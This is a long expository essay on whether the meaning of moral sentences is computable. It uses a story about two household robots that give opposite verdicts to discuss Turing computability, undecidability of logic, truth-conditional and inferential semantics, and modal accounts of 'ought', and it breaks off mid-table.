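# Is the Meaning of Moral Language Computable? The Arguments and What They Imply for Robots

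## What it would mean for the meaning of a moral sentence to be computable

Moral language is computable if a computer program could, in principle, grasp what people mean when they call an act right or wrong. In 2022 a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute concluded that no program could, in an argument built around a story about two robots.

*The (Uncomputable!) Meaning of Ethically Charged Natural Language, for Robots, and Us* (Bringsjord, Hendler and colleagues, 2022) presents a story set in 2030. The Rubensteins, a couple with two young children, own a household robot called Rodney. While the parents are out, the children ask Rodney to do something that breaks one of the family's ethical principles. Rodney replies, "Doing that would be (morally) wrong, kids." The children protest, correctly, that the Müller family's robot, Ralph, does it all the time. The act breaks no principle of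 the Müller household, and when the children there make the same request, Ralph replies, "Okay, doing that is (morally) fine, kids." The puzzle is what the two replies mean.

Bringsjord and colleagues hold that a sentence gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. From a formal version of that idea, they conclude that understanding language at the human level is Turing-uncomputable, which means that no computer program could do it, however much time and memory it had. They use moral language as their example, but the conclusion does not depend on anything specific to ethics. They hold that it already follows from sentences logically simpler than the two robots' replies. If the argument succeeds, it also applies to much everyday language about non-moral subjects.

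The five people who think no computer can fully understand "wrong" also work on programs that reason about what is wrong. Three of them, with another colleague, wrote the chapter just before this paper in a volume on trustworthy AI, according to their laboratory's publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022). That chapter is about using formal planning to help machines make "maximally ethical" decisions. Four of the five had also applied their theory of meaning to robots' culture-bound norms in a 2020 conference paper. This work need not contradict their view of computers, but seeing why requires knowing what "uncomputable" means.

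### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

People hoped to settle moral questions by calculation long before there were computers. Leibniz wrote in 1685 that people in a dispute might one day say "Let us calculate", and he wanted the method of calculation to cover ethics as well as physics and metaphysics. He never found such a method, and no one defined exactly what would count as one for another two and a half centuries.

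Informally, something is computable if there is an effective method for working it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes such a method as a finite number of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry out an effective method, such as long multiplication, with only paper and pencil and without any insight or ingenuity.

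Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced the informal notion of computability with a precise one by describing a machine. It has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many conditions. Its condition and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next. It can only write a symbol, erase one, move one square left or right, and change condition. Turing's first example prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end, on alternate squares because Turing kept the others free for rough work. It has four conditions, one for each step: print 0 and move right, move right again, print 1 and move right, then move right again and start over. A table of such steps is a program. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other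 machine from its own tape and imitates it. An ordinary computer is a better-engineered universal machine with limited memory.

A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input, and uncomputable otherwise. When the output is yes or no, logicians call the question decidable or undecidable instead.

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at the claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever an effective method can, now called the Church-Turing thesis. Nobody has a generally accepted proof of it, since one of the two notions it connects is informal, and Turing described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". The best-known evidence for the thesis is that Church's definition of computability looked nothing like Turing's, and other logicians proposed further ones, yet all of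 them pick out exactly the same functions.

The thesis concerns what a person can do by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the common reading that it limits every possible machine. It leaves open whether some physical device could do more, and whether people do more when they are not working by rote. Some imaginary devices could do more. If a machine took one second over its first step and half as long over each step as over the one before, it would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds, and could then answer questions that no Turing machine can. But *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) points out that every known digital computer, and any network of them, is equivalent to a Turing machine in what it can compute. The same is true of standard quantum computers, although they may be faster. So if Rodney runs on any known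 kind of hardware, Rodney cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

### The halting problem

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a program, started on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Textbooks usually credit this "halting problem" to Turing, although the formulation comes from Martin Davis in the early 1950s.

Englert and colleagues give a proof that runs roughly as follows. Suppose a program A can take any program B and any input, and always report correctly whether B stops on that input. Programs are text, so one program can be the input of another, or even of itself. We can then build a new program, A′, that contains A. Given the text of a program B, A′ uses A to find out whether B stops when its input is its own text. If A reports that B stops, A′ enters an endless loop; otherwise, A′ stops.

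We can then run A′ on its own text. If A′ stops, A must have reported that it stops, but that report sends A′ into the loop, so it does not stop. If A′ does not stop, A must have reported that it does not, but that report makes A′ stop. Both cases are contradictory. Since turning A into A′ takes only a few lines of code, A cannot exist.

Half of the job is still easy, because anyone who runs B and watches will see it stop if it does. If B never stops, they may never find out, because even after a very long run it might still stop at the next step. This kind of question is called semi-decidable, which means that a machine can confirm every "yes" but may run for ever on a "no".

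### What Church and Turing proved about logic

First-order logic connects programs to Rodney's remark to the children. It is the standard formal language for reasoning about things, their properties and their relations. It has names ("Rodney"), predicates ("is wrong", "breaks"), the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the two quantifiers "every" and "some", which range over things. For example, one can write this argument in it: every act that breaks a Rubenstein principle is wrong in the Rubenstein house; what the children want breaks a Rubenstein principle; so what the children want is wrong in the Rubenstein house.

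The argument is good whatever "breaks" and "wrong" stand for. Logicians call a formula valid if it is true under every interpretation of its names and predicates. An argument from finitely many premises is good in this sense exactly when the formula "if all the premises, then the conclusion" is valid. A general test for validity could therefore be used to check whether the conclusion of any such argument follows from its premises.

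In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called finding such a test the main problem of mathematical logic, and wrote that a computational treatment of logical formulas was "to be expected". They had some reason for confidence, since Hilbert and Paul Bernays already had a procedure for propositional logic, the part without quantifiers. Leopold Löwenheim's 1915 work had also dealt with the monadic part, which allows quantifiers and properties such as "is wrong" but no relations such as "breaks". In 1936 Church and Turing separately proved that no procedure covers all of first-order logic, and Hilbert and Ackermann removed their prediction from the 1938 edition of their book.

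The proof works because first-order logic is rich enough to describe Turing machines. For any machine and any starting tape, one can write a formula that amounts to "if a machine with this table starts on this tape, it eventually stops", and can do it in such a way that the formula is valid exactly when the machine really does stop. Anyone who had a test for validity could then solve the halting problem. (Turing's own version used the question whether a machine ever prints a certain symbol, but the idea is the same.)

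First-order validity is also semi-decidable but not decidable, which means a machine can confirm that any valid formula is valid but cannot always identify an invalid one. By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, every valid formula has a proof, and Turing showed how a machine could list all the provable formulas one after another, so every valid formula eventually appears in the list. An invalid formula never appears, and the search for it may never end. Searching for a proof of the formula's negation at the same time settles some cases, but many formulas are true under some interpretations and false under others, and neither search succeeds for those.

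### Representing, inferring and judging

Computing the meaning of a sentence can refer to turning the sentence into a representation, working out what it entails, or judging whether it is true. The results of 1936 have very different implications for these three tasks.

*Semantics and Semantic Interpretation*, a textbook chapter, contrasts shallow representations of meaning, which may record little more than the main verb and who plays which role, with deeper ones that also capture quantifiers, modifiers and restrictions on types. For Rodney's sentence, a shallow representation might be the label "wrong" attached to an action and a doer. A deeper one has to specify what "that" refers to, record that nobody has done it yet, as "would" indicates, and leave out "kids", which only shows whom Rodney is addressing. It may also need to include the household, because Rodney's claim flatly contradicts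 Ralph's if it is written as "wrong(act)" but not if it is written as "wrong(act, Rubensteins)". A computer can write down either version, but which one is correct depends on what "wrong" means.

The undecidability of logic limits what we can find out about formulas, but we can still write them down. For example, "This program stops on this input" is easy to represent, but it can be extremely hard to determine whether it is true.

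A representation also has to be of some use in reasoning. In *Corpus Annotation and Inference with Episodic Logic Type Structure*, Kim (2018) wanted a representation that models the semantics of the language adequately, that programs can recover accurately from text, and that supports general inferences. Kim judged that the representations then in use did not quite meet all these needs. So a program may have a representation of "Doing that would be wrong" and still be unable to infer much from it.

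Inference draws conclusions from what a sentence means. If doing that would be wrong, then Rodney ought not to do it. If Rodney's remark rests on a rule of the house, then there is such a rule. Does it also follow that Ralph acts wrongly every day? The children's protest is an inference in the other direction, from "Ralph does it" to "it is all right", and anyone who follows the conversation has some idea of how good that inference is. Every sentence has infinitely many consequences, so we cannot ask a machine to list them all, but we can ask it to answer correctly whether any proposed conclusion follows. If the sentences and background assumptions need full first-order logic, Church and Turing proved that this question is undecidable. A machine can confirm every conclusion that follows, but it cannot always recognise one that doesn't. If a weaker logic is enough, there may be a method that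 always gives the correct answer.

Judging whether a moral sentence is true is a different task. Suppose the children want Rodney to read them a visitor's diary, and the Rubensteins have a rule against reading other people's private papers. If "wrong" means "against the rules of this house", Rodney can check a list of rules to see whether reading the diary is wrong. If the rule were instead never to do anything that will hurt a guest, Rodney would have to predict how the guest would feel. And if the question is whether reading the diary is wrong regardless of the house rules, answering it requires a view about morality itself.

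According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), problems stated in moral language can in principle be computed if moral sentences can be true or false and philosophers can properly define the terms in them. One way is to check a formula against a Kripke structure, which is a set of possible situations with links between them. But this kind of formal semantics treats meaning as a mechanical operation inside the model and doesn't connect the model with the world. A program could find "wrong" true of the diary-reading in every situation it considers, even if no one has shown that those situations match what happens in the Rubensteins' living room or that the label "wrong" in the model stands for wrongness.

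The children's protest shows that understanding a moral remark is different from judging it to be true. They understand Rodney well enough to argue back, but they think the remark is false. A robot could also judge correctly without understanding. If it had a table that marked each household act as "wrong" or "fine", it might return only true verdicts and still be unable to tell what follows from any of them. Bringsjord and colleagues place meaning in inferential connections, so their claim is mainly about inference. It could hold even if moral truth were easy to compute, and a proof that moral truth is uncomputable would not establish it.

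### Slow, vague and not yet programmed

Uncomputability is different from what people mean in everyday talk when they call a task impossible for a computer. They mean that it would take too long, that nobody can say exactly what the task is, or that nobody has managed it so far.

A question can be decidable even if answering it takes a very long time. For example, we can decide whether any formula of propositional logic is valid by writing a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the formula's basic statements, and checking each row. With three basic statements the table has eight rows. With a hundred it has about 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about forty trillion years, though a cleverer method often gives the answer quickly. The halting problem is undecidable however fast the machine is, because the proof above puts no limit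 on how long program A may take to reach its answer.

With moral words, uncomputability is more easily confused with vagueness. A vague question has no sharp answer in borderline cases, whereas every instance of the halting problem has one, because the program either stops or does not. Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which everyone understands but may struggle to apply to rhubarb, coal, or a lettuce eaten at lunch. "Wrong" is surely at least as vague. Proving a function uncomputable, however, requires defining its correct value for each input exactly, since otherwise no machine's output could be incorrect. The vagueness of "wrong" therefore does not support the 2022 claim, and if anything makes it harder to prove. A proof that the meaning of Rodney's sentence is uncomputable must start from an exact theory of that meaning, so the paper needs a formal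 semantics because the common observation that ethics is subtle is not enough.

Failure to program something so far does not show that it is uncomputable. When Hilbert sought a test for logical validity in 1928, the lack of one looked like unfinished work. Proofs in 1936 established that no such test can exist, just as no fraction has a square of two. If robots keep misunderstanding "wrong", that shows at most that their programs are poor. If a proof of uncomputability is sound, no better program will overturn it, although a better program may well do everything its household asks of it.

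That last possibility is real because only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, never a single question. Any yes-or-no question with a definite answer is answered correctly either by a program that prints "yes" or by one that prints "no", even if nobody knows which. The same holds for any finite list of questions. A Rubenstein childhood contains finitely many requests, so a table of correct replies to all of them exists in the mathematical sense, though nobody could draw it up in advance. A claim that understanding is uncomputable therefore has to be about an open-ended ability to cope with any sentence that might come along.

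Large parts of an undecidable family of problems can be decidable. A program with no loops or backward jumps always stops, and a machine can easily check whether a program has any. Criteria like this one settle infinitely many instances of the halting problem, though any collection of them that a program could apply will miss or misjudge infinitely many others. In logic, a program can in principle decide whether any propositional or monadic formula is valid. If one treats "breaks a Rubenstein principle" as a single property, the argument that what the children want is wrong in the Rubenstein house contains no relations. It therefore falls within the monadic logic that Löwenheim studied, and a very simple program could confirm that it is valid.

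## Two theories of meaning: truth conditions and inference

Before a program can check the argument about the Rubenstein house, someone has to translate the argument's English sentences into a form the program can use. The right form depends on what meanings are. In model-theoretic semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the conditions under which it is true, while in inferential semantics it is the sentence's role in reasoning. A machine would therefore have to do different things to understand Rodney under each theory.

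### Truth conditions, built up from words

The logician Richard Montague wrote in 1970 that he saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logic. In *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973), he wrote an exact grammar for a small part of English and paired each grammatical rule with a rule for combining meanings. Linguists still build on this method.

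In the sentence "Every child protested," the verb stands for a function that takes an individual and returns "true" if that individual protested and "false" if not. The noun "child" works the same way. "Every" takes two such functions, one after the other. In the table, λ (lambda) marks a gap to be filled, and ∀x means "for every x".

| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| child | child |
| protested | protested |
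| every | λP λQ ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) |
| every child | λQ ∀x (child(x) → Q(x)) |
| every child protested | ∀x (child(x) → protested(x)) |

Filling the gap P with "child" gives the fourth line, and filling Q with "protested" gives the last one, which means that for every x, if x is a child, then x protested. In the Rubenstein house this is true exactly when both children protested, whatever the parents and the robot did. Montague treated names the same way. "Rodney" stands for λQ Q(rodney), so a single rule joins a subject to a verb whether the subject is "Rodney" or "every child".

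The account so far covers only one situation. For Montague, the meaning of a sentence is a function that gives its truth value in every possible situation. He needed this for sentences such as "Rodney must be quiet", whose truth depends on situations other than the actual one. One sentence entails another if, in every model, the second is true in every situation where the first is true.

A machine can do much of this, including deriving the last line of the table. An ambiguous sentence such as "Every child broke a rule" yields two formulas, one on which all the children broke the same rule and one on which they may have broken different ones. To check a formula against a full description of a household, the machine goes through the members one by one. It doesn't need to list all possible situations, which would be impossible, because the formula is a finite rule for the whole function. Entailment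 is harder. "Every child protested" translates into a first-order formula, and first-order entailment is only semi-decidable. Montague's own logic also quantifies over properties, and on its standard interpretation, no machine can even confirm all of its valid formulas.

Nothing in the derivation explains what a child is. Simonelli (2023) points out in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* that theories of this kind assign the property of being red to the word "red", and that any further account of that property falls outside their scope. If we replaced "child" with "teapot" throughout the table, a machine would go through the same steps. Montague narrowed the gap with meaning postulates, which are conditions that every admissible model must satisfy, such as "every cat is an animal". But a meaning postulate is an inference in another form, so one may ask why the theory should not start from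 inferences. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) raises a different difficulty, which is that "1+1=2" and "π is irrational" are true in all the same possible situations, so a theory based only on those situations cannot distinguish their meanings.

### Meaning from rules of proof

Inferential semantics reverses the order of explanation used in truth-conditional semantics. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building knowledge bases through dialogue, explains that truth-conditional theorists take an inference to be good because it preserves truth, while inferentialists take the meaning of a sentence to consist in what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with.

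Logical words are the clearest case. In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen gave each of them rules for introducing it into a proof and rules for eliminating it again:

- **Introducing "and":** from A and B separately, infer "A and B".
- **Eliminating "and":** from "A and B", infer A, or infer B.
- **Introducing "if":** suppose A, derive B, then drop the supposition and infer "if A, then B".
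- **Eliminating "if":** from "if A, then B" together with A, infer B.

In the lecture *inferentialism for everyone*, Restall (2025) treats such rules as definitions. Someone who grants A and grants B but is still unsure about "A and B" has not understood "and", because there is no fact about the word to learn beyond its rules.

In 1960 Arthur Prior showed that inference rules alone are not enough to give a word meaning, by inventing the word "tonk". Its introduction rule lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and its elimination rule lets us infer B from "A tonk B". So from "Rodney is a robot" we can infer "Rodney is a robot tonk the moon is made of cheese", and then "the moon is made of cheese". Each rule is acceptable by itself, since the first works for "or" and the second for "and". But a program that applied both correctly could prove every sentence in the language from any other.

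The English philosopher Michael Dummett called the missing requirement harmony: what we may infer from a sentence should match what we needed in order to assert it. Dag Prawitz, a Swedish logician, had already supplied a test. If a proof introduces a word and immediately eliminates it, we should be able to cut out the detour. For example, if we infer "A and B" from A and B, and then infer A, we can skip both steps because we already had A. Or suppose we derive B from the supposition A, infer "if A, then B", and apply that to a proof of A. We can put the proof of A in place of the supposition and reach B directly. We can't cut out the detour with tonk, because a proof of A need not contain a proof of B.

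Nuel Belnap's reply to Prior, which Restall adopts and develops, is to consider the whole language instead. A new word should be conservative, which means that adding it makes no position expressible in the old vocabulary newly inconsistent. It should also be unique, so that two words introduced by the same rules are interchangeable. Restall rewrites the rules for "if" as one two-way rule: B follows from some premises together with A exactly when "if A, then B" follows from those premises alone. Tonk's rules can't be rewritten this way. If we make one of them two-way, "A tonk B" becomes equivalent to A or to B, depending on which rule we choose. Even for "and", being conservative depends on which inferences the language already allows. Its rules take us from p and q to "p and q" and then to p, so they are not conservative in a language whose speakers refuse to infer p from p plus an irrelevant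 q.

For logical words, switching theories makes less difference to a computer than one might expect. By Gödel's completeness theorem, inferentialists and model theorists accept the same first-order arguments as valid, so first-order validity is undecidable on either view.

The computer scientist Nissim Francez has extended this approach from logical symbols to English. In *Proof-theoretic Semantics for a Natural Language Fragment* (2010), he and Roy Dyckhoff gave introduction and elimination rules for English sentences with determiners such as "every" and "some", transitive verbs and relative clauses. The introduction rule for "every" lets us conclude "every child protested" if we can assume that an arbitrary individual j is a child and derive "j protested", using no other assumption about j. The elimination rule lets us infer "j protested" from "every child protested" and "j is a child".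 Francez and Dyckhoff take the meaning of a sentence to be the collection of its canonical proofs, roughly those that end by introducing it. They then work out the meanings of words and phrases from the meanings of the sentences that contain them.

This approach avoids both models and possible situations. But Francez and Dyckhoff take the meanings of the simplest sentences, such as "j is a child", as given from outside, so "child" is no better explained than in Montague's table.

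### Inferences that depend on the other words

Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, extends the inferential account to words like "child" and "rain". His *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* draws on Frege, Dummett and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and takes the notion of material inference from Sellars. For example, "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is a good inference, but replacing "wet" with "dry" makes it a bad one. *Elenchus* uses this pair to show that logical form cannot explain the difference, since both inferences have the same form. The difference comes from the meanings of "rain", "wet" and "dry", which for Brandom partly consist in such inferences. The word "if" comes later, and lets speakers state an inference they already accept, such as "if it is raining, the streets will be wet", and argue about whether it is true.

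The traditional objection is that such inferences leave out a premise. On this view, "It's a cat, so it has four legs" is logically valid once we supply the missing premise "All cats have four legs". Topos Institute replies that a cat that loses a leg would then stop being a cat. We could add the premise "it has not lost a leg", then "it was born with four legs", then something about radiation, but there is no reason to expect the list ever to be complete. Adding "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*) doesn't help either. In *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (2025), a lecture at Lund University, Brandom argues that by adding this clause we only admit that there are unlisted exceptions. He says the Latin phrase would have to be a "magic spell" to turn a defeasible reason into a conclusive one.

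This seems right about ordinary reasoning, but it conflicts with a requirement that logicians since Tarski and Gentzen have usually placed on consequence relations. They require them to be monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Mathematical reasoning is monotonic, but reasoning in medicine and law is not. *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics* (Hlobil 2026) illustrates this with two pairs of examples. Chest pain radiating to the left arm of a middle-aged man is a good reason to think he is having a heart attack, but not once we learn that his ECG and cardiac enzymes are normal and that the pain gets worse when he moves. A signed contract is a good reason to think that someone must pay $1,000, but not if they signed it under duress.

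### Whether perception and action count

Inferentialists disagree about whether an inference can begin with perception or end in action. "Strong" inferentialists include rules that connect perception to sentences, as when we see a traffic light and call it red, and rules that connect sentences to action, as when we stop because the light is red. "Hyper-inferentialists" allow only rules that connect sentences with other sentences. Brandom describes his own theory as strong, and most commentators agree, but Simonelli argues that it is hyper-inferentialist and that this is a good thing.

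The argument is that strong inferentialism is circular. Its rule for perception would be something like "anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to claim 'The ball is red'", which uses "red" to pick out the balls when the theory is supposed to explain what "red" means. Simonelli's alternative brings in perception through claims about perceivers, so that every step goes from claims to a claim. If the ball is red, the lighting is good and the ball is in front of Anna, then Anna is positioned to see that the ball is red. If she is also a capable perceiver of colours, we may infer that she sees that it is red. Being an adult human is a defeasible reason to count her as capable, and being colour-blind rules that out.

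Many philosophers regard hyper-inferentialism as hopeless. Timothy Williamson, for instance, doubts that links between sentences could explain how words refer to things outside language. Others, such as John McDowell and Michael Kremer, would explain neither representation nor inference in terms of the other. That avoids the circularity, but Simonelli points out that it also abandons inferentialism.

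The circle matters less to someone building Rodney, because an engineer can connect a camera to the word "red" with a detector and some examples, without needing a definition that avoids the word. The other side of the dispute matters more for a machine. A computer with no camera and no arms could apply every one of Simonelli's rules to other people's reports. If hyper-inferentialism is true, such a computer could have the full meaning of "red", which also bears on language models trained on text. If strong inferentialism is true, the program also needs the right connections to the world, which reasoning with sentences cannot replace.

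### A good inference that a new premise defeats

Implication-space semantics is a formal version of Brandom's theory. Daniel Kaplan introduced it in a 2022 dissertation at Pittsburgh, and Ulf Hlobil and Brandom developed it in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*. It starts from a list of good inferences and derives the meaning of each sentence from it.

Suppose everyone agrees that a particular animal is a cat, and consider two further sentences about it, "It has four legs" and "It lost a leg". A candidate implication pairs any set of these sentences as premises with any set of them as conclusions. Two conclusions together mean "one or the other", and an empty set of conclusions means that the premises are incompatible. There are four possible sets of premises and four possible sets of conclusions, so there are sixteen candidates.

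| What we add about the cat | The premises clash | So it has four legs | So it lost a leg | So one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | yes | no | yes |
| it has four legs | no | yes | no | yes |
| it lost a leg | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| both | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The cat example comes from Topos Institute, and *A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism* (Brown, 2026) works through the same pattern using letters. The two differ only in the top left cell, which Topos Institute marks "yes" but says matters little. The cell in bold is the interesting one, because we may infer that the animal has four legs if we know only that it's a cat, but not once we learn that it lost a leg.

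The meaning of a sentence has to reflect this sensitivity to further information. Brandom's illustration in *Roles and Reasons* (2025), another of the Lund lectures, is a hungry lion near a gazelle. Anyone who understands "lion" expects it to attack. They also know that this expectation would fail if an elephant had squashed the lion flat, but not if a beetle were sitting on a different branch of a distant tree. Brandom calls the additions that keep an inference good, or would make a bad one good, its range of subjunctive robustness. In symbols, if I is the set of good implications, the range of an implication from premises Γ to conclusions Δ is

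RSR(Γ, Δ) = {(Θ, Ω) : (Γ ∪ Θ, Δ ∪ Ω) ∈ I}.

We can use the table to check all sixteen possible additions to the inference to "It has four legs". Fourteen leave the inference good. The other two spoil it. One adds only the premise "It lost a leg", and the other adds that premise and lists "It has four legs" as a conclusion a second time.

Each sentence then has two roles, one as a premise and one as a conclusion, each fixed by a range of this kind. The cat example shows why both roles are needed. Negating a sentence swaps its roles, so "It did not lose a leg" has the same role as a premise that "It lost a leg" has as a conclusion. According to the table, "It has four legs" also has this role as a premise, so "It has four legs" and "It did not lose a leg" are interchangeable as premises. But they differ as conclusions. From its being a cat, we may infer that it has four legs but not that it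 never lost one, because losing a leg does not clash with being a cat. Brown finds six distinct roles in this pattern, so a vocabulary of two sentences allows thirty-six possible pairs of roles, each a possible meaning.

All of this is computable. Brown has written a software library, ROLE.jl, that takes a list of good implications and evaluates what follows from what, including for sentences built with "not", "and", "or" and "if". Large vocabularies are difficult to handle because n sentences have 4ⁿ candidate implications, which is about a million for ten sentences and about 10³⁰ for fifty. Brown hopes to make this more manageable by splitting a large vocabulary into largely unrelated parts.

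An inferential theory of meaning does not by itself imply that computers cannot work out meanings. With a finite vocabulary and a complete list of good inferences, a program can in principle work out every inferential role. But someone has to supply the list. As Hlobil says, whether the inference about chest pain is good is a medical question, whether the one about the contract is good is a legal one, and no formal theory can settle either.

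### Adding "every"

Until 2026, implication-space semantics covered only propositional logic. Extending it to quantifiers was difficult because the usual rules for "every" fail when inferences are defeasible. Hlobil gives an example with two beer bottles in a fridge. We learn that if Bottle-1 is in the fridge, it is empty. People rarely keep empty bottles in fridges, so we may still infer that there is beer in the fridge, presumably in Bottle-2. If we learn instead that every bottle in the fridge is empty, we can no longer infer this. Yet the usual rule would let us keep the conclusion when we replace a premise about one thing with the corresponding, stronger premise about everything.

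Hlobil's solution is to treat "every" as a very long "and". As a premise, "everything is F" has the combined role of all its instances, including the one about Bottle-2. As a conclusion, it requires each instance to follow, and also requires that for any group of instances, one or another of them follows. The second requirement doesn't follow from the first in a setting where adding a conclusion can spoil an inference.

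Restall assumes that proofs can be chained, so that we can prove something once and then build on it. Hlobil shows that we must give up chaining if we want defeasible inferences, all of classical logic and the two-way rule for "if". From "it's a cat" we infer "It has four legs". Classical logic takes us from there to "If it lost a leg, it has four legs", since in classical logic any conditional with a true consequent is true. If we could chain these steps, the two-way rule would let us infer from "it's a cat" and "it lost a leg" that it has four legs, which the table rules out. A program that combines all three cannot simply store its conclusions and use them as premises later.

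Hlobil also proves that the new theory contains classical first-order logic. A single model is enough for this. In that model, a basic implication is good only when some simple sentence is both a premise and a conclusion. Once we add "not", "and" and "every", the model's good implications are exactly those of classical logic. We can then add defeasible inferences to the good basic implications without losing any classical ones.

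A short program can decide whether a basic implication is good in that model, because it only has to look for a repeated sentence. But by the theorem of Church and Turing, no program can decide what follows from what among the model's complex sentences. The undecidability therefore comes from relations and from quantifiers over infinitely many things, and it can arise even when the underlying inferences about cats or contracts are straightforward.

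### Whether roles combine and whether speakers share them

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) and elsewhere, Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore made two influential objections to theories of this kind. One is that inferential roles are not compositional. Meaning is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, which would explain how we understand sentences we have never heard before. But suppose someone believes that brown cows are dangerous. Then "dangerous" is part of the inferential role of "brown cow", but it doesn't seem to be part of the role of "brown" or of "cow".

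Implication-space semantics has a good answer to this. The range of "Bessie is brown", used as a premise, already records what happens when we add "Bessie is a cow": "Bessie is dangerous" then follows. So we can compute the role of "Bessie is brown and Bessie is a cow" from the roles of its parts, and the danger comes out. *Roles and Reasons* gives the general procedure. Brandom writes the meaning of A as a pair ⟨a⁺, a⁻⟩, its role as a premise and its role as a conclusion, and does the same for B. The operation ⊔ combines two roles by adding their premises together and their conclusions together, and ⊓ requires an inference to be good for both roles. Two of his clauses are:

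- **not A:** ⟨a⁻, a⁺⟩
- **A and B:** ⟨a⁺ ⊔ b⁺, a⁻ ⊓ b⁻ ⊓ (a⁻ ⊔ b⁻)⟩

These clauses match the proof rules of the corresponding logic exactly, whatever material inferences we start from. That refutes the claim that roles cannot combine at all, but it doesn't show that they combine throughout English, where "fake gun" does not mean "fake and a gun" and "Anna believes that" needs its own clause. The answer also depends on the role of "brown" already containing everything anyone could infer from something's being brown together with any other premise, which strengthens the other objection.

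That objection is about holism. If every inference contributes to meaning, changing one cell of the cat table changes what its sentences mean. Someone who thinks cats regrow lost legs would put "yes" in the bold cell, which would change the roles of both "It lost a leg" and "It has four legs" for that person. Real speakers differ on thousands of such points, so no two of them would mean the same thing by "cat", and their apparent disagreements about cats would only be differences in what they mean.

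One way out is to let only some inferences count toward meaning, so that "it's a cat, so it's an animal" helps to fix the meaning of "cat" while "it's a cat, so it has four legs" expresses only a belief. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had found a principled way to draw this line. If Topos Institute is right that a person must master the four-legs inference to grasp the concept of a cat, the line isn't the one between inferences with exceptions and inferences without them. Another suggestion is that a word need only have similar inferential roles for different speakers. Fodor and LePore answered that two roles are similar when they share many inferences, and that two people share an inference only if they mean the same by the sentences in it.

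A better reply is that meaning depends on which inferences are good by the norms of a public language, regardless of what each speaker infers. Brandom's account of "lion" allows for this because someone who has the concept must be able to tell some good inferences from bad ones, but may be ignorant of many and mistaken about others. The person who thinks that cats' legs regrow would then mean the same thing by "cat" as the rest of us, but be wrong about cats. This reply works well when speakers share one set of norms, but less obviously when they follow different ones, as the Rubensteins and the Müllers seem to with "wrong".

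In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom also denies that people must mean exactly the same thing by their words to communicate. A listener keeps score by tracking what follows from a remark given the speaker's other commitments and what follows given the listener's own. A robot could do this by keeping a separate record for each person it talks to. But a proof that meaning is uncomputable requires one definite set of good inferences, and scorekeeping gives a different set for every speaker. Public norms would provide a single set if someone could state them exactly.

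## What words like "wrong" mean when households disagree

Rodney tells the Rubenstein children that an act would be wrong, and Ralph tells the Müller children that the same sort of act is fine. Whether the robots contradict each other depends on what "wrong" means, so their replies are a good test case for theories of moral language.

In Bringsjord and colleagues' story, both robots could be right on almost any theory, because they are judging different acts in different houses. Suppose the children want to hear a visitor's diary, and everyone ought to respect the rules of the house they work in. Then reading the diary aloud is wrong for Rodney and fine for Ralph, much as driving on the left is wrong in France and fine in Britain. For a proper test, both robots must judge the same act. Suppose a neighbour asks each of them whether it would be wrong to read out a diary that a guest has left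 in a third house, which has no rule about private papers. Rodney applies the Rubensteins' principles and says it would be wrong, while Ralph applies the Müllers' and says it would be fine.

In *The Meaning and Use of Normative Language*, Pravato (2016) sorts theories by what they imply about disputes like this one. "Invariabilists" believe in a single correct moral standard (or perhaps a few), so they think exactly one robot is right, as when two people disagree about whether Los Angeles is in California. Error theorists think neither robot has said anything true, because "wrong", like "witch", applies to nothing. Everyone else thinks both robots may be speaking correctly, and has to explain how that is possible.

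### "Ought" and the best available possibilities

In the 1970s, Angelika Kratzer began to develop what is now the standard account in linguistics of words like "must", "ought" and "may", in papers such as *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977). We can extend it to "wrong" by reading "that would be wrong" as "you must not do that".

Without some such account, as Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, points out, English would need one "must" for Connecticut law, another for Massachusetts law, another for the house rules at Ned's, and so on without end. Kratzer has a single "must" and lets the context supply two things. The modal base is a set of relevant facts, which determines the situations that are available. The ordering source is a set of ideals, such as laws, house rules or somebody's goals, which ranks those situations. A situation u is at least as good as a situation v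 if u meets every ideal that v meets. In symbols, where g(w) is the set of ideals in force in the actual situation w,

u ≤ v exactly when {p ∈ g(w) : p is true in v} ⊆ {p ∈ g(w) : p is true in u}.

The best situations are the available ones that no other available situation beats. Rodney must do something if Rodney does it in all of the best situations, and may do it if Rodney does it in at least one of them. Suppose there are three things Rodney could do this afternoon, and two ideals to judge them by.

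| What Rodney does | Nobody reads private papers | Someone entertains the children |
|---|---|---|
| reads out the diary | no | yes |
| reads out a storybook | yes | yes |
| reads nothing | yes | no |

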